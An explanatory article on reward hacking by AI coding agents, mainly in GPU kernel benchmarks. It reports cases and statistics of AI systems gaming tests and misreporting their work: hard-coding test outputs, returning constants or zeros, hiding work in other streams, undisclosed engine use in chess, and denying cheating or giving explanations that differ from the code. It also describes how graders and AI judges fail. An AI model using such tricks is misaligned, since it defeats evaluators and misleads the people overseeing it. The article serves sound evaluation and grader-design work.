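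Hard-coding was far more common on the ambiguous problems. Codex did it on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. One of these problems asks for a pair of numbers. A vast number of pairs are correct for the input 1, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent that adds this pair to an otherwise correct program is working around a faulty test, and Gabor and colleagues accept that some such behaviour could be benign.

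### What the model writes about its own work

Code comments and the model's reasoning can help identify a reward hack when the output alone is not enough. The program that printed 0 for large inputs included a comment saying that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. This is a guess about the tests rather than a step in solving the problem, so it suggests that the model knew its program was incomplete.

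METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that models cheat knowingly. The models exploited bugs in scoring code, showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. This rules out the explanation that they couldn't understand the request. It is weaker evidence that a model cheated knowingly in a particular run, because a model may correctly answer a direct question about a rule without having applied the rule while working.

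A model's denial that it cheated is much weaker evidence than an admission. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model's explanation can also mislead a human reviewer who is checking for false alarms. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated judge had marked as cheating. Based on the model's account of its solutions, the judge seemed to be wrong. A closer reading showed that the numbers in that account differed from the ones in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. A reviewer therefore has to compare the explanation with the code, which for a kernel means running it on inputs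 where its output would differ from what the explanation implies.

### Making the rule explicit

If a model broke a rule because it misunderstood the task, stating the rule clearly should stop it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a chess test. Hoang told the model in the prompt that the test measured "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. The model had access to Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final message.

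Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the decisions to come from the model's own thinking, without mentioning engines or tools. In five games, the model read the definition first, never used the engine and lost every time.

Five games is a small sample. Even if the model used the engine in 45% of games under this wording, it would avoid the engine in all five about 5% of the time. But Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings and ran the five most promising ten times each in fresh tests. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten, and replacing it with "your own knowledge" cut it to three in ten.

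Hoang distinguishes failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one, and concludes that the result weakens the case that the model knowingly broke a rule. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count an available engine as part of its ability. In one game, the model used the engine after the prompt had asked for its own reasoning, and that game is better evidence of a knowing breach than the original 20 games.

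In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that this does little to reassure users. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings to see which worked, but someone giving a model real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. The objection is sound, but it concerns whether the model is safe to use and doesn't show that the model knew it was cheating.

Good behaviour under a stricter prompt can't prove that the earlier behaviour was innocent. The new wording may change behaviour by hinting that someone is watching for cheating, rather than by correcting a misunderstanding. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a single line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line stated no rule about how to solve the task, yet Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to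 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

Cheating that continues after a clear prohibition is more informative. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 runs audited individually. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, models cheated in 37.1% of the runs that passed. They searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the evaluation's files. The strictest prompt listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

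That prompt reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This suggests that clear rules matter a good deal, but the remaining cheating is hard to attribute to vague wording. Eight models still passed by cheating, four cheated more under a stricter prompt, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. Gallego's winning sumcheck kernel got round a ban on hard-coded settings, which shows that clear rules can fail to prevent cheating in kernels too.

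### AI judges and their errors

Reading thousands of programs and transcripts by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly use another language model to review them. This worked well on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, where GPT-5 flagged one legitimate program and missed none of the known hacks, and GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors. The judge was given only the problem and the final program. On ambiguous problems, it missed two hacks because each program was fitted to an incorrect test case that the judge hadn't been shown, which made the hack look like an honest mistake.

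These counts depend on only 12 confirmed hacks among 308 submissions. Gabor and colleagues checked a sample of the submissions that no method flagged and assumed the rest were legitimate, so the judges may have missed more hacks. The researchers expect judging to be harder in large codebases than in contest problems.

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrong accusations when hacking is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found 18 hacks in 789 runs, with a judge that missed 16.7% of hacks and falsely flagged 4.6% of legitimate runs. If those rates apply to the same 789 runs, the arithmetic is:

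| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 18 | 15 |
| Legitimate | 771 | about 35 |

About 70% of the flags would be wrong. They are still useful for deciding which 50 runs a person should read, but an automatic penalty based on them would fall mostly on honest work. NIST, for example, has people check every case of successful cheating that its transcript reviewer reports, and warns that the reviewer may have missed others.

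GSO's HackDetector adds a majority vote. GPT-5 receives the relevant tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a written rubric, then gives several independent verdicts on whether the model's patch is a hack. The GSO team reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts are hacks. About 18% of attempts are hacks that pass the correctness tests, though only 1% to 5% also reach 95% of the expert's speedup, as the benchmark requires. Adjusting the leaderboard for hacks moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth.

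Voting reduces random errors. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. Voting doesn't correct an error that all the votes share, such as one caused by a rubric that treats every lookup table as a hack. The team tuned the system by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it detected, which helps to find false alarms but not hacks it missed.

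In one of the GSO team's examples, a function had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive so that it could fetch the rows in one quick step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, and the function then returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests contained no such list. The team calls this a hack, but the code alone doesn't establish that, because a hurried programmer who thought three points were enough could have written the same lines.

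*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant's report from METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, describes a false alarm on a GPU kernel. The challenge asks for a fast kernel that computes a conditional running total, and it uses Claude to look for cheating. The participant added num_stages=2, a standard Triton setting that can hide delays in reading memory. The output was correct and Claude's written review found no evidence of hacking, but the system flagged the kernel anyway and barred it from the leaderboard. The flagged version processed about 423,000 numbers a second, slightly fewer than the baseline of about 430,000, so there was no suspicious speedup. Since the review and the verdict contradict each other, the fault may lie in the software that converts the review into a verdict. This is one person's account, so it can't show how often such errors occur.

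Rerunning a model in a changed environment can test a judge's findings. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had an AI agent audit runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software fixes. The agent concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful fixes. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which supports the finding that retrieval had inflated the score.

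If the auditor was right, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but sealing the environment lowered it by only 14. The model could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the answer. So a model that retrieves a solution may still have had the skill to write one, and a correct program is poor evidence that the model did the work.

Efroni plants loopholes in command-line and coding tasks, each with an automatic detector, so the method doesn't need a judge. An agent that uses a planted loophole leaves unambiguous evidence. The method can't count hacks that use other loopholes, and an agent that recognises that a loophole was planted may not use it.

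### How often the newest models cheat

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to the headline of a TechRadar story by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

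| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance. The order of neighbouring ranks is less certain because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, goes from 1.2% to 7.8%.

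Gray Swan also uses a broad definition, which includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and didn't report it. That could be cheating or carelessness. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes individual verdicts harder for outsiders to check. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

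On HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark from peralice's group, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, while Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both. Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told about a benchmark, so some of its low rate may come from recognising tests. peralice found that Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task with an exploitable grader that wasn't designed as bait.

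Rates vary this much even when the model and the evaluator stay the same. Gabor and colleagues note that METR found o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7% on another set. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) quotes another METR result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark, MirrorCode. A low rate on Gray Swan's everyday agent tasks is encouraging, but a developer who wants to know how often a model games a kernel grader has to measure it on kernel tasks.

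## What stricter checks found in kernels already counted as correct

Several groups have applied stricter checks to AI-written kernels that a grader had already accepted. Between 4% and 71% of those kernels failed, depending on the study and the standard. The range is wide mainly because the groups disagree about what counts as an error.

### Twelve checks on 2,638 kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited kernels from the public training data of *Dr. Kernel*. The data has 8,920 worked examples, each ending in a Triton kernel meant to replace a PyTorch module. They selected 3,134 kernels covering seven kinds of operation, including matrix multiplication, softmax and sums. They then dropped those with no recorded speedup, no floating-point input to vary, or a failure caused by the software setup, leaving 2,638.

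The dataset doesn't record whether a kernel passed a correctness test, so Shah and Shrestha inferred that kernels with a recorded speedup had been "accepted". When they ran their own copy of KernelBench's original test, 166 of these 2,638 kernels failed even that.

The audit compares each kernel with the original PyTorch module, computed in 32-bit precision. Some checks require an exact match. Others use a tolerance based on how rounding errors build up in a sum:

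tolerance ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the rounding step of the number format, N is how many numbers the kernel adds, and the scale reflects the size of the values. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit precision, the tolerance is about 0.00003 times the scale, compared with KernelBench's original 0.01.

| What a kernel must do | Kernels that failed | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Give NaN or infinity wherever the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
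| Give the right values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other input shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep a 32-bit running total when the inputs are 16-bit | 352 | 13.8% |
| Stay within the rounding limit when a sum is reordered | 351 | 13.7% |
| Work in 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat extremely small numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Survive inputs that expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
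| Give identical bytes on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Give the right gradients | not run | |
| Fit the chip's limits on memory and registers | not run | |

The last two checks need information that this collection doesn't contain.

1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on a smaller group of 1,043 (39.5%) with faults that no error tolerance would make acceptable. These kernels turned a NaN or infinity into an ordinary number, gave different output on repeated runs, reused the same output memory between calls, caused a GPU error or didn't run. One matrix multiplication, with a recorded speedup of 4.04, was fast because it returned the same block of memory every time instead of allocating a new one, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

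The 39.5% depends heavily on the check for NaN and infinity. Without that check, it falls to 8.7% (229 kernels). The 62.1% falls less, to 42.9%.

The study doesn't divide the failures into reward hacks and accidental bugs, or count constant outputs separately. It has no speed baseline, so an unfair baseline can't explain any of the gap.

### How well the finding is defended

An obvious objection is that the checks are so strict that almost any outsider's kernel would fail. Shah and Shrestha offer four answers.

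The researchers ran seven of their own kernels through the audit, and all seven passed every check that applied. This shows that a kernel can pass if the people who write it know the checks. But the researchers had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, and the test of other shapes applied to only one. That test had earlier caught a real fault in one of the seven. The fix made both the kernel and its reference reject mismatched sizes, so the result changed from a failure to "not applicable". Kernels by independent experts would have been a more convincing control.

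To justify the tolerances, they added errors of known size to the output of correct kernels. The check on values rejects relative errors above about 0.00004. This threshold is well above the error of a correct kernel, about 0.0000003, and well below the smallest error from a real fault, 0.0024. This supports the 62.1% figure but is irrelevant to the 39.5% figure, which uses no tolerance.

Third, the auditors' copy of KernelBench's test agreed with the original on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This is good evidence that KernelBench would accept these kernels, but it isn't evidence that the stricter audit is right to reject them.

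The most direct evidence is a manual review of 31 kernels that passed KernelBench's test but failed the audit. Shah and Shrestha judged 16 broken outright, 8 wrong only under a tight tolerance, and 7 outside the audit's scope. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't apply to the whole collection. But the review suggests that the automatic count of failures includes some kernels outside the audit's scope.

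They also draw a conclusion from how the two tests disagree:

| | Passed the audit | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Passed KernelBench's original test | 985 | 1,487 |
| Failed KernelBench's original test | 14 | 152 |

A test that is merely stricter rejects kernels that the looser one accepts and rarely does the reverse, which is the pattern in the table. Shah and Shrestha are wrong to argue that such a test would disagree in both directions. Better evidence of a blind spot is that even with KernelBench's tolerance tightened to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, 1,263 kernels passed its test and failed the audit.

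Results from a second collection, 213 kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, partly support the objection. All 213 failed at first, largely because the audit used 16-bit inputs on kernels written for 32-bit ones. Excluding those failures, Shah and Shrestha reported that 20.2% failed, most of them when given a new input shape. Only one of the 213 failed the check on values.

### The case against the strictest standard

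ReLU returns the larger of its input and 0. A kernel that computes it with CUDA's standard maximum function loses any NaN in the input, because that function ignores the NaN and returns 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. The two give the same results on ordinary numbers.

Someone running a finished network may never feed such a kernel a NaN. If one did appear, an earlier step would already have failed and the answer would be useless anyway. The task descriptions also don't mention NaN, so the audit tests behaviour that the kernel's author may never have meant to support, as Shah and Shrestha acknowledge. They make a similar allowance for extremely small numbers, which fast kernels often round to zero on purpose, by leaving that check out of the 39.5%. Including it would raise the figure to 43.7%.

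They reply that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so the module defines correct behaviour. This argument is strongest for training, where a NaN is a sign of a fault. Their own kernels produced NaNs twice during development, once from an overflow and once from a setting that had drifted out of range. A kernel that replaced NaNs with ordinary numbers would have hidden both faults. Infinities also have a routine use in many attention programs, which mark forbidden positions with −∞ so that softmax gives them a probability of 0.

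So 39.5% is fair for kernels that must replace PyTorch in training, but too harsh for kernels that will only process ordinary numbers. The 8.7% isn't a good substitute, because it leaves out every kernel whose values are simply wrong. The 608 kernels that gave wrong values on varied inputs are probably more relevant to most users, although some of those inputs were as extreme as a million.

The repeat-run check also rejects a usable sum if parallel threads add the numbers in a different order each time, and, like Wafer's check, it fails correct random samplers.

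### Planted bugs and generated tests

An audit of a real collection of kernels can't show how many faults it missed, because nobody knows in advance which kernels are wrong. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, avoided this problem by planting the faults. The study used 24 small kernels and stand-in programs, 15 of them correct and 9 containing the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Sarkar's test varied the shapes and number formats and compared the output with a 64-bit reference. It caught all the faulty ones and passed all the correct ones. With one more pair added, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

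One planted bug shows why the shapes matter. Triton reads a row in blocks whose length is a power of two, so a row of three numbers needs one filler. In a softmax the filler should be −∞, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the total. The faulty kernel uses 0, which adds e^0 = 1 to the total, so for the row (0, 0, 0) it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. A row of 256 needs no filler, so the bug has no effect there. The kernel failed 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases, but none of the 10 cases where Sarkar used only regular sizes.

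The sample is tiny and Sarkar wrote the bugs, so, as Sarkar states, the result of 9 out of 9 can't be used to estimate how often AI-written kernels are wrong. An ordinary benchmark would probably also have caught at least one of the nine. One faulty kernel leaves out the factor of 0.5 in GELU, a function used in many networks, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, while KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of less than 0.02 at that value. Sarkar's comparison test passed this kernel, which suggests that the test was weaker than KernelBench's.

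A tighter tolerance would catch more such faults, but it could also fail correct code. Shah and Shrestha cite a companion paper by Sarkar in which fitted tolerances raised detection of planted faults from 73.2% to 82.4% but failed 20 of 1,882 correct controls that had all passed before.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* tested kernels written for KernelBench itself, using test cases that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The researchers concluded that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. They criticise the benchmark for not varying array shapes or memory layouts, and give an example of an accepted kernel that used its threads incorrectly. The 31% figure doesn't separate such bugs from reward hacks.

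### A fairer baseline and hidden inputs

A correct kernel can still have a misleading speedup. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues changed both the speed baseline and the correctness test. They gave seven models five attempts at each task, with no feedback, and kept the fastest correct kernel.

Zhang and colleagues changed the baseline by turning on TF32, a shortened format for 32-bit numbers. Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA chips, can process numbers in this format much faster, with slightly less precision. PyTorch users can turn it on for matrix multiplication with one line of code, but KernelBench times PyTorch without it, so a program that only turns it on can look like a better kernel.

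For correctness, they tested each kernel on the usual inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

With both changes, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Its kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but the slower ones pulled the average below 1. The new baseline caused most of the drop. On operation sequences, it cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. The baseline accounts for about 95% of that drop on a log scale. On single operations, the hidden inputs cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90. There, the baseline accounts for about 62% of the drop on the same scale.

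The hidden inputs exposed at least one hack. GPT-5.5's program for ReLU checks whether the input has the benchmark's exact shape, 4,096 by 393,216. If so, it returns the input unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers and 374 times faster than PyTorch. For any other shape it runs a real ReLU kernel, so it would have passed a test that varied only the shape.

The stricter checks also caught ordinary bugs. Another GPT-5.5 kernel calculates a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. When those two numbers are nearly equal, rounding error can be larger than their difference. The kernel passed on the usual inputs but was off by as much as 0.236 on inputs three times larger.

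Zhang and colleagues found 53 tasks where only the new baseline made a large difference to at least one model, 29 where only the hidden inputs did, and six where both did. They don't say how many of the 35 tasks affected by hidden inputs involved hacks and how many involved bugs. They report that negative inputs caught the most failures, mainly in programs that relied on positive numbers.

Before calculating these scores, Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks whose correct answer, they say, is zero whatever the weights. GPT-5.5 had returned zeros on all three, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Leaving them in would have raised its score on the operation sequences from 0.85 to about 0.98. For one of the three, which averages a group normalisation, the answer is zero only while the layer has its initial settings. The same limit applies to Sakana AI's kernel for the same operations.

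Models can write fast kernels despite the 0.88. In the 16-bit format BF16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on operation sequences. Stricter tests can also raise the average. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct single-operation kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but the average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels that failed the tighter tolerance were mostly slow ones with long sums, where ordinary rounding errors can exceed 0.0001.

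### The hacks left among 453 fast kernels

After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the code of each one, and both models flagged the same six. The researchers judged two to be legitimate because they were only tuned to a fixed size. They classified the other four, 0.9% of the 453, as hacks.

Three of the flagged kernels show how hard that label is to apply:

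- One calculates an average loss over about a billion numbers but matches the targets to rows instead of columns. With random data the average hardly changes. This could easily be an indexing mistake.
- Another multiplies a running product along a row and stops once the product is exactly 0, leaving the rest as zeros. Since 0 times any ordinary number is 0, the kernel is correct unless a NaN or infinity comes later.
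- A third divides by √32 instead of measuring a vector's length. The vector has 32 parts that each normally have length 1, so the shortcut is right unless one of the parts is zero or nearly so.

The number of wrong kernels may also be higher than four. Sonnet alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that stayed within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for differences over NaN and other edge cases. The researchers call those arguable, yet their list of hacks includes the running product, which is wrong only in an edge case.

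### Removing tasks instead of retesting kernels

The speedup that Lange and colleagues reported fell from 3.13 to 1.49 because they left out the KernelBench tasks that their METR-style filters had flagged, not because any kernel failed a new test. They don't say how much of the fall came from tiny or nearly constant outputs and how much from wasteful reference code.

A few extreme results can account for much of an average like this. If it is an ordinary mean over 200 tasks, one false 120x speedup adds 0.6 to it. Zhang and colleagues used geometric means, which are much less sensitive to outliers, so the sizes of the two falls can't be compared.

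Lange and colleagues' own benchmark, robust-kbench, has fewer tasks but tests each more widely. It varies the weights and input settings, and it includes the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust a network. To save GPU time, it first uses language models to screen the kernels for compilation, memory and numerical errors. The screens were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate, respectively, each tested on only 30 kernels, half of them correct. The screen for numerical errors misjudged about one kernel in four, so it can't replace running the kernel.

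### Auditing the graders

In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues collected 716 programs, including some from CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, and compared six graders' verdicts with their own. To pass their own check, a program had to give the right output, do the main computation in its own kernel, and finish its work within the timed period.

The second requirement needs a special test, because a program that calls NVIDIA's or PyTorch's library still returns the right answer. The researchers run the program again and replace the result of a suspect library call with random noise. If the final output changes by more than 0.1%, the program depended on that call.

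The audit passed 172 programs, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. Excluding the undecided programs, 51.7% to 66.9% of those a grader had accepted failed the audit, depending on the grader. The graders also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 5.2% to 12.2% of the programs that the audit passed.

In the CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI collections, between 51.9% and 67.5% of the accepted programs broke the rule against library calls, depending on the grader, while only 4.0% to 10.1% gave wrong output. Li and colleagues added that rule themselves. The original instructions hadn't generally forbidden library calls, so many of the programs that broke it did what their prompts asked.

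People who reviewed 120 of the programs were more lenient than the audit. They allowed library calls that a program openly declared, and the audit passed only about 63% of the programs they considered clean. By their judgements, about 44% to 52% of the accepted programs from the two collections would be bad, instead of 56% to 71%. The reviewers disagreed with each other on 29 of the 120 programs.

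The audit found no timing violations, but that isn't reassuring because it also missed the one program the researchers had built to hide work in another stream. An early version of CUDA-L1 used that trick in a third of its programs.

*KernelAudit* doesn't give a total for degenerate output because it leaves tasks with constant answers undecided. A program for such a task can still be wrong. For a task whose answer is always zero, a CUDA-L1 program returned a stored zero without using the GPU. When the reviewers created a second copy of the network, that copy had no stored zero and returned no array.

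Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) gives a partial count of degenerate output. The company, which makes training data and benchmarks, ran four AI agents on 100 kernel tasks, three times each. Its checks rejected 565 of the 1,200 runs, including 170 that would have counted as wins on speed alone. Gemini 3.7 Flash returned stale or constant output in 98 runs, about 41% of its failures. Turing doesn't give the same breakdown for every agent, so the total for all four is at least 98.

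### One kernel, several verdicts

The same behaviour can be an error in one audit and acceptable in another:

| What the kernel does | Shah and Shrestha | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a NaN into an ordinary number | Broken | Arguable | Undecided |
| Works only at the tested shape | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves the main computation to a library | Not tested | Allowed | Violation |
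| Gives different output on each run | Broken | No separate check | Undecided |

Zhang and colleagues point out that fixing a kernel's input size lets the compiler plan memory and unroll loops, which is often what makes a custom kernel fast. In one of their examples, a kernel built for exactly 64 channels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but given more than 64, it would ignore the extra channels without raising an error. In Gallego's held-out tests, 30% of winning kernels lost their gains, which shows that the benefit of such tuning can disappear when a user's settings differ. A kernel could keep the speed and avoid wrong answers by rejecting shapes it wasn't built for.

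The benchmarks also differ on whether to allow TF32. Zhang and colleagues allow it for both the kernel and the baseline, while Turing forbids it in tasks that specify 32-bit arithmetic. On one of Turing's attention tasks, 11 of 12 runs beat the target speed, but only the slowest passed. Seven of the rejected runs used Tensor Cores. A user who doesn't need full 32-bit precision might accept some of those kernels.

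### Kernels in production

NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems and 3,957 workloads, or about 17 input shapes per problem, taken from 124 real models. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes how the benchmark's site checks a kernel's correctness on every workload before timing it. One secondhand account is therefore wrong to say that a contest on the benchmark judged only throughput. The same account says that 235 top-ranked kernels from the contest later failed under production workloads, but no known primary source supports this. The number may be a misreading of the benchmark's problem count, because it would mean that a leading kernel failed on every problem.

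SOL-ExecBench does address the problem of an unfair baseline. It scores a kernel by comparing its time t_k with the time t_b of an optimised PyTorch version and the shortest time t_sol that the hardware allows:

S = (t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol))

A kernel that matches PyTorch scores 0.5, and one that matches the hardware limit scores 1. A score above 1 would mean the kernel ran faster than the hardware allows, so either it skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

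*FastKernels* (2026) describes a test of AI-written kernels inside production models. The researchers first put all of an agent's winning kernels into a model together, then dropped kernels where necessary to find a subset that could be deployed. To judge correctness, they compared the change in the model's output with how much the output varies anyway. This method allows for harmless rounding differences and can reveal faults that appear only when kernels work together. According to Turing's summary, the benchmark covers 46 model architectures, and the best agent reached 0.94 times the speed of the production code.

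## Building tests that a degenerate program fails

Audits find bad kernels after a grader has accepted them, when a model may already have trained on them. Having the grader reject them the first time is better, but it takes several kinds of check, because a check that catches constant output usually can't detect hidden work or a rewritten timer.

### Would the test notice a wrong program?

Developers can find out by giving the grader wrong programs on purpose. A negative control is a deliberately wrong program that a sound grader must reject. Every kernel grader should reject these five:

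| Negative control | A weak test that accepts it |
|---|---|
| A constant | A mean squared difference over a million random pairs, where the answer is always close to 2 |
| All zeros | A softmax over a very long row |
| A copy of the input | ReLU on positive numbers only |
| An output array that the kernel never writes | A comparison in which the array reuses memory that still holds the reference's answer |
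| For a sampler, the most likely token every time | A frequency test on a distribution with one dominant token |

The constant should be the one most likely to pass. Under KernelBench's rule, a right answer y_i accepts anything from y_i − t_i to y_i + t_i, where t_i is the tolerance for that answer. Some constant passes if all these ranges overlap, which happens when

max(y_i − t_i) ≤ min(y_i + t_i)

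A grader can check whether a constant output would pass by using the reference outputs of all its trials, without running any new kernel. If a constant would pass, either the test is too weak or the right answer is constant, and in both cases the developer should repair or drop the task.

Some graders have a narrower rule. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's benchmark rejects all-zero output when the reference output is nontrivial. A kernel could avoid that rule by writing 0.000001 everywhere, and only the tolerance would then determine whether it passed.

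KernelBench's unit tests include three adversarial kernels, all for matrix multiplication. The first never writes to its output array, the second overwrites its inputs with zeros and returns zeros, and the third moves the work to another stream. The grader must mark the first two as incorrect. The third returns the right answer, so its test requires only a warning about excessive speed. Matrix products have large, varied values, so these tests can't reveal a tolerance that is too loose for softmax.

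Developers also need to test a grader on correct programs, like those in Sarkar's study and Shah and Shrestha's twelve-check audit, because a grader that rejected everything would reject every negative control. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a pipeline with "offline auditors", which run correct, broken and deceptive programs through both of its verifiers and count the false acceptances and false rejections. The post gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it how accurate the two verifiers are.

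People who write wrong programs by hand cover only the mistakes they think of. Mutation testing produces wrong programs automatically. A tool makes one small change to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus or ending a loop one step early. The test should reject the changed program, which is called a mutant.

mutation score = rejected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

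An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can reject it. For example, a ReLU returns x if x > 0 and otherwise returns 0. Changing > to ≥ makes no difference, because both versions return 0 when x is 0. No automatic method finds every equivalent mutant, so people usually have to check by hand some of the mutants that pass the tests.

In a constructed example, a kernel sums each row of 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 1, and a mutant leaves out the last number. A typical total is 2,048, so KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of about 20. The missing number is never more than 1, so the mutant always passes. With tolerances of 0.0001, the allowed error is about 0.2 and the mutant fails on roughly 80% of rows. Du and colleagues used this method to find the softmax faults that KernelBench's tolerance hides.

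Mutation can also test a checker that relies on proofs. *LARK* (2026) describes a system that produces machine-checked proofs about AI-written kernels. The researchers made one change at a time to ReLU, softmax and matrix-multiplication kernels in three languages, and the system rejected all 42 mutants. It had already accepted the original kernels, so it doesn't simply reject everything.

But mutants are close to a correct program, and one small change rarely makes a matrix multiplication return all zeros. A high mutation score therefore doesn't replace the five negative controls.

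### Does the output depend on the input and the seed?

A metamorphic test runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs have the right relationship. Chen proposed the method, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a response to the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any single input. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the general form. If a relation R_i holds between the inputs, a relation R_o must hold between the outputs:

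R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For a kernel f that multiplies two square matrices A and B, the tester can add 1 to every diagonal entry of A. This turns A into A + I, where I is the identity matrix, and the product becomes AB + B. So a correct kernel satisfies

f(A + I, B) − f(A, B) = B

A kernel that returns a constant, such as zeros, or copies B gives a difference of 0. A kernel that copies A gives I. Neither difference equals an ordinary B, so all of these kernels fail. The tolerance must apply to the difference itself, because 1% of a large product could be bigger than B. In 16-bit formats, rounding could hide the difference, so the tester would add a larger multiple of I.

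A wrong matrix-multiplication kernel can still pass a test that adds the identity matrix I to A and checks that the output rises by B. For example, a kernel that multiplies B by the top-left entry of A would pass, because adding I raises that entry by 1 and the output by exactly B. An ordinary comparison with the reference would catch this kernel, so a grader should use both tests.

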